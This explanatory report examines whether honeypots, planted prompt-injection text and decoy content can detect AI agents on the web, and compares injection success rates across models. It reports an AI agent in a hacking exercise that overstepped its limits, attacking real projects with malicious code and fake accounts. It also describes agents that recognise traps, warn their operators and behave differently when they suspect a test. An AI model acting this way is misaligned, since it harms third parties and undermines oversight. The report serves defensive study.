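# Can hidden traps reliably detect autonomous AI agents on the open web?

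## What is an AI agent on the web, and what can a website see of it?

An AI agent on the web is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides step by step what to do on a website and does it. The user describes a task in plain language, and the program opens pages, clicks, types into forms and reports back. An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it and is responsible for its traffic. Several large companies now offer agents to the public. Meta's Muse, released in the United States in September 2026, runs its own browser and can book travel and check out. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, as Rijo reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026).

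Many site owners want to know when a visitor is an AI agent rather than a person. Some try to catch agents with hidden traps or puzzles, and others study the technical traces that a visitor's software leaves. A newer proposal is for agents to identify themselves with digital signatures. How well these methods can work depends first on what a website receives when an agent visits.

### One visit, from instruction to log

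Suppose someone tells an agent to book the cheapest morning train from Lyon to Paris on Friday. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that follows as a loop. The agent observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step, picks an action, carries it out through a browser, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

The agent first opens the railway's site. Its browser connects to the server and, before encryption begins, sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. This list varies between software. The browser then requests the page and includes several lines about itself. One of these, the user-agent string, names the software, but anyone can falsify it. The server returns the page, the browser displays it, and the language model receives some version of it. The model outputs an action, such as clicking the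 departure box, and the browser performs it. The model then receives the changed page, and the process repeats until the payment form, where many agents stop and give control back to the user to type in the card number. Rijo (2026) calls such handoffs routine in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*.

The railway's log now holds the visitor's network address, the time of each request, the pages requested and the user-agent string. If the site runs its own measuring script in the page, the log can also hold the screen size, the installed fonts, and the visitor's mouse movements, key presses and scrolling. Kang and colleagues recorded such events to the millisecond on their test site. Neither the user's instruction nor the model's reasoning reaches the server. The moment of handoff between person and agent is also hard to find afterwards. Microsoft, whose free analytics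 service Clarity counts agent sessions, told site owners that it cannot currently separate the agent's part of a session from the person's.

A site owner can use four kinds of evidence to identify what made those requests: traps, challenges, fingerprints and declarations. A trap is anything the owner places on the site so that a visitor's reaction to it reveals an agent. It may be a honeypot, which is a decoy server, page or file with no legitimate use, so any visitor to it is suspect. It may also be a prompt-injection trap, which is text meant for a language model to read and obey, and which a person or a simple script would not act on. A challenge tests what the visitor can do. The familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a task that should be easy for people and hard for machines. A fingerprint is the combination of technical and behavioural traits that lets an owner recognise the visitor's software.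 A declaration, the only one of the four that needs the operator's cooperation, is the visitor's own statement of what it is, made in the user-agent string or, more recently, in a signed request, whose cryptographic signature shows which key holder sent it.

### Crawlers, fetchers, scripts and agents

Most automated visitors are not agents. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, download pages in bulk so that a company can train models on them. Fetchers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, retrieve a page to answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot. Fetchers are easy to confuse with agents because both act on a user's request, but a fetcher only collects text. For this reason, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their experiments in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. In their tests, these assistants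 typically sent bare page requests, ran none of the page's scripts and clicked on nothing, which made them trivial to detect.

A scripted browser is closer to an AI agent. Frameworks such as Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright let a programmer drive a real browser through a fixed sequence of steps, so the page's scripts run and its forms are filled in much as they would be for a person. These programs tend to fail when a page presents something the programmer did not foresee. Most AI agents use the same frameworks, but a language model picks each step, so the agent can look at an unexpected pop-up and decide how to handle it. An agent may therefore share many technical traits with a script, but only the agent can fall for a trap written in English.

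### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Counting these visitors together changes the numbers by a factor of more than two hundred. In June 2026, bots overtook people online, making 57.6% of web requests. IBM's *The web's top user?* takes that figure, which covers every kind of automated request, from a tracker run by Cloudflare, a company that provides hosting and security to more than a fifth of websites. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that training accounted for 52% of that month's requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, up from 22% in spring 2025.

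A good current figure for agents alone is about 0.2% of visitors. It comes from *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), which covers 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days to 28 November 2026. Another 44% were other kinds of bots. Packer runs a detection service, Telltale Bot, which counts only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, so it misses simpler crawlers and fetchers. The service has a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they suspected a bot problem. Because Packer sells agent detection, he would have reason to prefer a higher figure.

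Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) reports a lower share of 0.09%, based on 497,870 agent sessions against about 546.4 million human ones on 28 November, the busiest day of that weekend. The count covers 979 shopping sites that Microsoft picked for having the most agent traffic. This selection probably favours large shops, so the share elsewhere could be higher or lower.

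Both counts include only recognised agents, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human. Rijo points out that Microsoft did not explain how it detected agents in an earlier study of 5.2 million agent sessions. The true share is probably higher than these figures, but neither source shows by how much.

Agent traffic is also growing fast. In December 2025 agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, against 74% for training crawlers, according to figures from the security company HUMAN reported by PPC Land. In October 2026 HUMAN saw 2.6 times as many agent requests as in September and roughly eight times as many as in August, and Muse sent 59% of them. The mix of agents is changing quickly too. Agentic browsers, which have an agent built in, generated nearly three-quarters of agent traffic in April, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). In October one of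 the best known, Perplexity's Comet, sent 3.6% of requests. Packer is sceptical of anyone who projects future growth from a few months of data.

### Why a site owner would want to know

Websites had reasons to keep automated visitors out before agents existed. Fraudsters use bots to try stolen passwords in bulk and to buy up tickets for resale. Scrapers copy content that the owner would rather sell or keep. Every visit also uses server capacity, which costs money, and Fayolle and colleagues add that sites lose advertising revenue when no person sees the page. More broadly, according to Fortune (2026), the web's business model, from advertising to the analytics that measure it, is built on the assumption that visitors are human.

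But an agent may be running an errand for a customer. Writing for Microsoft in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*, Naghdy (2026) describes an agent that finds the right product but gets stuck at checkout, so the shop loses the sale and the owner doesn't learn why. Such sales are still few. Microsoft Clarity detected a purchase in 10,251 agent sessions between 18 and 30 November, about 0.2% of the total, and people may have completed some of those purchases. A shop that turned away every agent that month would probably have lost little, though that may soon change with agent traffic growing at this rate.

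HUMAN Security describes a case in which a real customer's agent and a fraudster's agent browse, log in and check out in the same way. Even if the railway is certain that an agent is buying a ticket for the 7:30 to Paris, it needs to know whose agent it is to tell whether the buyer is a passenger or a scalper.

### Where an agent runs and how it reads a page

A local agent runs in the user's own browser or machine, and a cloud agent runs on its provider's servers. To a website, the two differ mainly in their network addresses. When Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to their test sites in early 2026, the local ones used the researchers' university connection, so their addresses had the same good reputation as those of people there. ChatGPT Agent, a cloud agent, always came through Cloudflare's infrastructure, and an address-reputation service marked 88% of its addresses as belonging to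 hosting companies. Skyvern, another cloud agent, came from 34 networks, and only 1% of its addresses were marked that way, which is consistent with its operator's advertised use of household connections. An address may therefore reveal a cloud agent, but an ordinary-looking address is not evidence that the visitor is a person.

How an agent reads the page matters more for traps. Kang and colleagues sort agents by their main method, since some combine several. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini work from screenshots, so they have to scroll to see more of the page and do not see text that the page keeps invisible. The open-source agent Browser Use reads the page's code, which can include hidden and off-screen elements as well as visible ones. The web-surfing agent in Microsoft's AutoGen framework relies on the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons,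 links, headings and form fields that browsers compile for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The tree omits much of the visual layout.

One agent can therefore miss a trap that another detects. Browser Use could read an instruction hidden in the code of the railway's page, but an agent that works from screenshots might not see it, so its failure to react would not show that the visitor was human. Text that appears only in the accessibility tree could reach AutoGen's agent, but it could also reach a blind passenger who uses a screen reader. Kang and colleagues built test pages around such differences. On one, a button appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel, to show whether the visitor found it by moving the mouse or went to it directly through the code. On another, the answer buttons of a quiz had internal labels that did not match their visible text.

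### robots.txt, the user-agent string and who uses them

Long before AI agents, the web had a voluntary system for crawlers to identify themselves. A site publishes a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts that particular crawlers should stay out of. A crawler gives its name in the user-agent string, reads the file, and may or may not comply. For example, OpenAI calls its search crawler OAI-SearchBot and its training crawler GPTBot, so an owner who wants a site to appear in ChatGPT's search results but not in OpenAI's training data can allow the first and disallow the second.

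Established crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, puts compliance at 98.5%. Kang and colleagues nevertheless call violations widespread. Both can be right if they are describing different visitors. Crawlers for search engines and search marketing head the list in the Known Agents index, while Fayolle and colleagues report that AI agents often do not follow the file. Operators defend this by saying that a person requested the visit. OpenAI warns that robots.txt "may not apply" to user-initiated page visits through ChatGPT-User. Google promises that its common crawlers always respect the file, but its agents generally ignore it, according to the company documentation that TollBit (2026) quotes.

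The user-agent string is only a line of text, so a visitor can easily give a false name. A website owner can check some names, because OpenAI and Google publish the network addresses their declared visitors use. This check does not help with a local agent, which connects from its user's own address.

Some operators declare their agents. In March 2026, for example, Google introduced the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its own infrastructure. Other operators don't make the extra effort to declare theirs, and an agent that works inside the user's own Chrome can send what Chrome sends. A third group hides its agents deliberately. Kang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity got round robots.txt by falsifying its user-agent string to pass as an ordinary user. The makers of the open-source tools Browser Use and Crawl4AI advertise that their tools can get past bot detection.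 In a website's logs, an undeclared agent may look exactly the same whether its operator deliberately hid it or never thought about disclosure.

### What "reliable" means

A detection method can miss an agent or wrongly flag a person as one. The false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags. A site could avoid all misses by flagging every visitor, or all false positives by flagging none, so a reliable method has to keep both errors low. False positives are the more serious error when agents make up about one visit in 500, because even a small false positive rate can then mean that the method flags more people than agents.

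A method's measured miss rate also depends on which agents its designers tested. It might catch every agent whose operator doesn't care whether it is identified, but none whose operator tries to hide it. Mistakes also differ in their consequences. The railway loses a fare if it turns away a person at checkout, but loses nothing if it misses an agent buying a ticket for its user. Handoffs between agent and user make mistakes harder to count. If the agent chose the train and the user typed in the card number, labeling the whole session as an agent's is only partly correct.

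## How do honeypots catch AI agents, and what have they caught?

Honeypots are appealing because they should produce few false alarms. If a railway puts up a decoy server, for example, no passenger has a reason to log in to it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on protecting language models from planted instructions, even treats any contact with a honeypot as hostile by definition.

That definition holds best inside a closed system. The same paper describes decoy tools that a company adds to the list of tools its own agent can call. No ordinary request would lead the agent to them, so the paper claims that every alarm is correct. By contrast, an address on the open internet gets uninvited visits from curious people and from scanning programs that try every address they can find. A login to the railway's decoy server shows that the visitor had no business there, but it doesn't show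 whether a language model was behind it.

To catch AI agents in particular, the owner needs a second test inside the decoy that agents react to differently from both scripts and people. Researchers have mostly relied on an agent's ability to understand a sentence it has never seen, which a script can't do, and to act on it faster than a person could.

### Palisade's decoy servers

The fullest public record of this approach comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe modifying Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a badly protected server. Intruders reach it through SSH, the usual way to control a distant computer by typing commands. The decoys had ten network addresses in various countries, and some had domain names that hinted at government or military secrets. The researchers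 also made sure the decoys appeared on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

Intruders saw the server's normal output with extra text added. The text addressed a language model and contained a small task, such as answering an easy general-knowledge question. According to Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer*, planted instructions can redirect an attacking agent because it takes in text the same way a chatbot does. If an intruder did the task, the server then asked for the instructions its operator had given it. Those instructions would have been much stronger evidence of an AI agent than completing the task, since a script has none and a person is unlikely to make some up.

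Before deploying the trap publicly, Reworr and Volkov tested it on their own hacking agent, which ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent took on a new task more readily than it revealed its instructions, so they asked for the instructions only after an intruder had complied with a first request. They also found that their agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type a response.

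Speed alone would have been useless for finding agents, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the servers also replied in under 1.7 seconds. The planted text wasn't enough either, since a person could read it and play along. Reworr and Volkov therefore used both tests, on these assumptions about how each visitor behaves:

| Visitor | Acts on the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
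|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes |

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, and eight of them, roughly one in a million, came from potential AI agents. An intruder counts as a potential agent if it responded to the planted text, and as a confirmed one only if it also replied quickly. In one of two sessions that Reworr and Volkov describe, the intruder complied with the text and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its instructions. In the other, the intruder complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person who happened to go along with the text, so fewer than eight of the intruders may have been agents.

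Later counts of agents are hardly higher. Dropzone AI, a security company, reported 12.4 million interactions since the launch in October 2024, with nine potential agents and three confirmed ones. The newest count, on the public page of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, covers 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025, with 14 potential agents and still only three confirmed. The 14 came from just seven network addresses, three of which account for ten of the potential agents, so the number of separate attackers could be about half of 14.

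The miss rate behind these figures is unknown. Reworr and Volkov measured how well the trap worked on their own agents, but they could not count the agents that broke into the servers and ignored the text. They also note that their decoys received only a small part of attack traffic, and that attackers who target better-protected systems may use methods that are never tried on a public SSH server.

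### Agents that gave themselves away by their behaviour

Amazon recently caught a probable agent without any planted instructions. Its cloud division runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys that records about two billion interactions a day. One decoy, which Amazon described on 3 December 2026, posed as an MCP server, a type of server that gives AI agents access to outside tools and services (Antipov, 2026, *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*). Its fake tools appeared to hand out cloud credentials and run commands.

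A visitor requested the list of tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, it had picked the one that supplied credentials and used it correctly. It then carried out 94 actions in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without a single syntax error. It tried five methods to extract the decoy's fake data, switching each time one failed.

Amazon reasons the same way as Palisade. The visitor used unfamiliar tools, which a person could have done but a script couldn't. It did so in a third of a second, which all but rules out a person. Amazon still has only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. That seems about right, since the evidence comes from one session and nobody has confirmed what the visitor was.

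The timing in this session also complicates Palisade's test. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, but the longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and coincided with changes of tactic. If the visitor was an agent, a long pause can mean that a model is working out a new plan. The slow intruder in Palisade's study, whom Reworr and Volkov took for a person, may therefore have been an agent.

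A smaller catch came from a decoy website that the security researcher Mario Candela built with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework. According to a summary of Candela's paper on daily.dev, the pages contained fake credentials and text meant to redirect a language model. Within hours, 58 requests arrived over 19 minutes from a single exit point of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Candela concluded that they came from an AI agent. The visitor found credentials in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display, switched between several programs and changed strategy partway through. It sent its requests in bursts.

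These signs all come from the visitor's behavior, and none is a reply to the planted text, so the capture is weaker evidence of an AI agent than a Palisade session that passed both tests. A skilled person with a few scripts could also switch tools and change plans over 19 minutes, and because the visitor used Tor, nobody can trace them to check. The visitor did try the fake credentials, which shows they were looking for a way in.

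Reworr has since helped to design traps that don't rely on an agent obeying planted instructions, which companies increasingly train their models to resist. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the intruder reveals itself by completing a step it needs to reach its goal. For example, a fake service may require a written record of a change before it releases a password, and the wording of that record helps to identify the model that wrote it.

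Pasquini and colleagues combined the agent's wording with any model name it gave, and picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. These tests address a different question from Palisade's because every visitor was an AI agent. They show that a decoy can distinguish between models, but not how often it would misidentify a person or a script as an agent.

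### Decoys that slow or stop an attack

Some decoys can be useful even when they don't identify anyone. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) groups its defences under the three words of its title. Cloaking misdirects an agent so that it overlooks the things worth stealing. Honey is bait that appeals to language models in particular, and an agent that takes it exposes itself. Traps delay an agent, for instance by keeping it going in circles. The paper sets out six strategies and 15 techniques, most of which exploit weaknesses such as language models' biases and limited memory rather than using planted instructions.

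Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the defences on 11 machines from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players practise hacking by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. They report protecting all 11. This is an impressive result for defence, but it measures whether the attacks failed. A site owner who wants to know who is visiting needs to know what share of agents took the bait and what share of other visitors did so by accident.

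A more recent test suggests that decoys still work against much stronger models. Tracebit (2026) set an agent running OpenAI's Astra model against systems with and without decoys. With several kinds of deception in place, the average run took 81 minutes instead of nine, and the cost of running the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The agent still completed 1.1 objectives per run, down from 2.4. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in this result.

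Some defences in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* get an attacking agent to run the defender's code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's machines. Pasquini and colleagues regard such methods as a form of hacking back and say they are not generally applicable. The objection is stronger for an ordinary website, because the agent may belong to a customer.

### Planted text on an ordinary web page

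Anyone who breaks into a decoy server is at least trespassing, whereas most visitors to ordinary web pages are innocent. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) tested what planted text would catch on ordinary pages. For 11 days in April 2026, Monperrus put one of three prompts, chosen at random, into pages of a personal website. People couldn't see the prompts, but software could read them in the page's code. Each prompt told an agent to send a request to a particular address, including the agent's name and a label identifying the prompt. Monperrus counted a request with both as a full confirmation and a request with only the label as a partial one.

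The address received 48 requests from outside, none of which was a full confirmation. Monperrus's main count has eleven partial confirmations, although another of his tables implies ten. At least seven of these came from visitors that identified themselves as crawlers in their user-agent strings, four as OpenAI's GPTBot and three as Baiduspider, from the Chinese search company Baidu. Others identified themselves as Firefox, an ordinary browser, so they could have come from an agent, a script or a curious person.

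Even the partial confirmations are doubtful evidence of a language model. GPTBot sent the label, but it left the name blank or returned the placeholder that marked where the name should go. Monperrus takes this as an attempt to follow the instruction, but it looks at least as much like a program that found a web address in the page's code and opened it without understanding the sentence around it. Monperrus gives that explanation for several requests from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Some of those requests included stray punctuation from the surrounding text.

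One request under Baiduspider's name filled in "claude" as the agent name but left out the label. Monperrus suggests that Baidu's crawler may run on Anthropic's model Claude, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single request and the Baiduspider name could be false.

Palisade's intruders had to answer a question, which a program can't do by copying text from the page. By contrast, an address that visitors only have to open will attract crawlers, which open addresses routinely. If the railway planted such an address in its timetable, its log would probably fill with crawler visits long before an agent visited.

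Monperrus's experiment ended when someone reported the hidden text to the site's hosting company as a breach of the company's rules. The text only caused a harmless request, but from the outside it looked like an attack on visitors' software. A shop that planted similar text could face the same complaint.

Hidden links avoid some of this trouble because they don't tell anyone to do anything. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which adds hidden links to sites that enable it. The links lead to a chain of AI-generated pages whose content is factual but unrelated to the site, so a crawler wastes effort without collecting false information. Cloudflare also uses these pages to identify bots, reasoning that no real person would go four links deep into them.

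The number of links a visitor follows works as a second test, because it separates a determined visitor from someone who clicked by accident. It can separate machines from people, but not language models from simple scripts, since a script that follows every link will go as deep as any language model. An agent booking a train also has less reason than a crawler to enter the maze. AI Labyrinth is therefore a trap for crawlers, and the railway would learn little from it about who is buying its tickets.

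### Decoys that show where content went

A site owner can also plant content that exists nowhere else and see where it turns up. The owner doesn't have to recognise the visitor, because the evidence appears later in someone else's product.

Cloudflare used this method in its dispute with Perplexity, whose answer engine searches the web and summarises what it finds. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public link led to. Each domain's robots.txt file disallowed all automated visitors, and Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers described their content. According to Cloudflare, when the site blocked the declared crawler, requests arrived with a user-agent string matching Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT,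 which read the robots.txt file and stopped.

Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages to answer users' questions, not crawling in bulk. It also accused Cloudflare of blaming it for millions of daily requests that came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud.

Cloudflare and Perplexity are partly arguing about different things. BrowserBase's traffic affects estimates of how often Perplexity visits sites without identifying itself, and Cloudflare's test with unpublished domains can't settle that question. The test does show that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had refused it access, which Perplexity's reply doesn't explain. But Cloudflare prompted the visits by asking Perplexity questions, so the test is good evidence that Perplexity would get around a block to answer a user and no evidence that it collected the pages unprompted.

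Reddit describes a similar trap in a lawsuit it filed in federal court in New York in October 2025 against Perplexity and three companies it accuses of scraping. According to the complaint, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's answer engine could produce its contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or one of the other companies must have taken the text from Google's search results. This is one party's account, and it depends on Reddit having closed off every other route to the post. Perplexity responded that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and does not train AI models on them.

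If Reddit is right, whoever copied the text never visited its site, so no trap on its own pages would have caught them. Planted content can expose this kind of indirect copying, which is an advantage over the other decoys, but it is much less useful for recognising an individual agent. Reddit could name a company whose product contained the text, but it could not identify any entry in its log as an agent. An agent that buys a train ticket publishes nothing afterwards, so marked content would never reveal it.

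### Few agents, or a weak trap?

Palisade's three confirmed agents are the clearest catches here, since they understood the planted text and replied faster than a person would. Even so, such a catch shows only that a language model probably produced the reply. A person may have been watching the agent and directing it between steps. The decoy's log does not identify the operator, and it can't show how many other agents passed through unnoticed.

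The number of catches depends on how many agents come and what share of them the trap catches. Fourteen catches could mean 14 agents and a perfect trap, or 1,400 agents and a trap that misses 99% of them. Even 1,400 agents would be only about one in every 12,000 interactions with Palisade's servers. So the count is fairly good evidence that agents were rare among attackers on those servers up to the end of 2025, unless the trap was extremely weak.

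A decoy SSH server provides poor evidence about agents elsewhere, because most of them have no reason to break into a server. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of HUMAN Security's figures for 2025, reports that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic involved shopping, media or travel. That figure includes crawlers as well as agents, but it suggests that such a decoy is a bad place to look for agents that visit a railway's website. Agents also made up a tiny share of traffic that year, so a decoy on a shopping site might have caught few of them too.

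Hostile agents can miss a decoy as well. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) describes a campaign in September 2026 in which AI agents attacked universities in East Asia for about 48 hours. The operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, gave the agents a list of network addresses and a goal, and they chose the steps themselves. They found and exploited a flaw that Amazon believes was previously unknown. One failed operation ran for about 16 hours and 148 actions. Amazon said that "agentic offensive operations are already happening" (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

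Amazon discovered these agents without a honeypot. On 10 September, its analysts came across the server that controlled them, which the operator had left open to anyone on the internet. The agents worked from a list of real universities, so a decoy whose address wasn't on the list would probably have recorded nothing, however good its second test was.

A trap can also miss an agent that visits it. An agent that works from screenshots may never receive hidden text, and a more capable model may read the text and ignore it. A low count could therefore mean few agents or a weak trap, and the owner can only tell which by testing the trap on known agents. Reworr and Volkov did this before putting their decoys online, but they used agents built on GPT-4o, so their results may no longer hold for agents in late 2026.

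## Do capable agents notice or ignore hidden traps?

Palisade's trap worked on GPT-4o because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text. Security researchers call this prompt injection and treat it as a flaw, since a malicious page can use the same weakness to hijack someone's agent. An agent that follows a hidden instruction in the railway's timetable to give its name might also follow one on a scam site to give its user's card number. Developers are therefore training agents to ignore such text. As they succeed, agents become safer for their users but harder for site owners to catch with planted instructions.

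Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, describes live web pages with hidden text meant to make agents send payments, delete data or leak information. It also classes the text that some site owners use against scrapers as an attack, though a low-severity one with a protective purpose. Both are commands from a page the agent's user didn't write, so training an agent to refuse the harmful ones will usually make it refuse the protective ones too.

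### How often planted instructions still work

Most of the detailed figures for browser agents come from Anthropic. In August 2025 it was testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act on web pages. Planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases when the agent worked on its own without safeguards, according to Willison (2025). In November Anthropic tested a newer version against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this rate as still a meaningful risk.

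The 2026 results don't show a steady decline in attack success rates. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, lists one successful attack in 148 browser tests of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. VentureBeat put the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 at about 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The models and the attacks both changed between these tests, so the jump to 31% could reflect a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both.

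The conditions of the Opus 5 test make its result more convincing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model never saw the 129 scenarios in training, and Anthropic chose ones in which the agent always viewed the planted text, so it can't have passed by overlooking the text. But with only 129 scenarios, planted text with a true success rate of around 2% could still fail every time.

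Tests of agents that operate a whole computer through its screen are easier to compare over time. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In July, Anthropic reported that 7.14% of attempts in this kind of test succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 5.

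Other developers' models are less resistant. Anthropic compared several on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and others. It contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and between 20.0% and 43.9% against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but safeguards probably don't explain Claude's lead, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

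A site owner usually gets only one attempt per visit. On a single attempt, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. If the railway's hidden text worked as often, it would catch about one in 500 Opus 5 agents and one in 32 Sol agents. The actual rates could be higher, because the benchmark's attacks try to cause serious harm and an agent may be more likely to follow a harmless request. They could also be lower, because experts refined and selected the benchmark's attacks.

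Some evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He thinks the training is working, but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

That is a serious problem for users, but it doesn't make the trap a reliable way to detect agents. A thief can profit from one success in a thousand attempts, whereas a site owner needs the trap to work on most agents. The trap would also mainly catch the agents with the weakest protections, which aren't necessarily the ones a site should worry about.

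### Agents that recognise the trap

In their November 2026 paper, Pasquini and colleagues directly tested whether planted text could identify attacking agents. They had five models, including Opus 5, try to break into a decoy server. Some versions of the server contained a published prompt injection with instructions to send the name of the agent's model to a particular address. In 30 runs, no agent sent its own name. Every agent whose messages the researchers analysed called the text a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 of 21 then called the server a honeypot or trap because of it.

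Even so, the agents sent 27 messages to the address. Some were empty, and others contained a placeholder or the false name that one version of the injection had supplied. An owner who only wanted to know whether a language model was present would have learned something from these messages, even though the agents had recognized the text as an injection. But these agents were trying to break in, so they had a reason to try any address they found. An agent with an ordinary task, such as buying a train ticket, might well ignore the address.

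Recognising the trap didn't stop the agents from attacking either. They reported it to their operator, and one recommended warning other agents about it. This may be worse for the defender than failing to detect the agents, because a decoy the operator knows about is of little further use.

An agent is much more likely to recognise a decoy if its operator has told it to look for one. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study of Rouxii, an AI agent for testing security, which correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time otherwise. Anyone can study the code of an open-source honeypot, so a custom-built decoy may be harder to recognise. Still, the gap suggests that changing the prompt, without improving the model, could enable an agent to recognise a decoy it previously missed.

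Staged environments also contain accidental clues. In a third of Pasquini and colleagues' 60 runs, the agent came across the lab's internal name for the machine, which included the word "trap". The researchers excluded those runs when counting suspicions. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

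An agent's suspicion can also be wrong, as an incident at AISI showed in July 2026. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

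AISI later replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

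An agent's suspicion is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do next. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, and Pasquini and colleagues' agents kept attacking a server they had called a trap. If newer models do behave better because they suspect a test, an agent could be less hostile toward a convincing decoy than it would be elsewhere.

### Three explanations for the same silence

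Suppose an agent visits the railway's timetable and doesn't react to the hidden instruction. It may never have perceived the text. It may have read the text but declined to follow it, as it would any command from a web page. Or it may have recognised the trap and deliberately avoided it. In each case the log contains only a page request, as it would after a person's visit.

If the bait is in a separate file, the site owner can use the log to tell visitors that never requested it from those that received it and didn't use it. If the bait is text in the page itself, testing it on known agents helps only if they are certain to see it, as in Anthropic's 129 scenarios. Even then, the test can't explain why a particular visitor didn't respond.

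It is harder to tell whether an agent recognised a trap or refused as a matter of routine, because the difference is in the agent's reasoning, which the site never receives. Pasquini and colleagues could separate the two only because they ran the agents themselves, so they could read each agent's messages and reasoning during the attack and question it afterwards. However, asking an agent whether something looked suspicious may prompt the suspicion, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the justification a model gives for its behaviour can be invalid.

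In Monperrus's experiment, no visitor fully carried out the planted instruction. This result is therefore consistent with all three explanations, and also with no agents having visited.

### Traps that don't need obedience

A trap can use bait instead of planted instructions, and better resistance to such instructions wouldn't help an agent avoid it. In principle, an agent might explore a decoy out of curiosity or try a fake password because it needs one.

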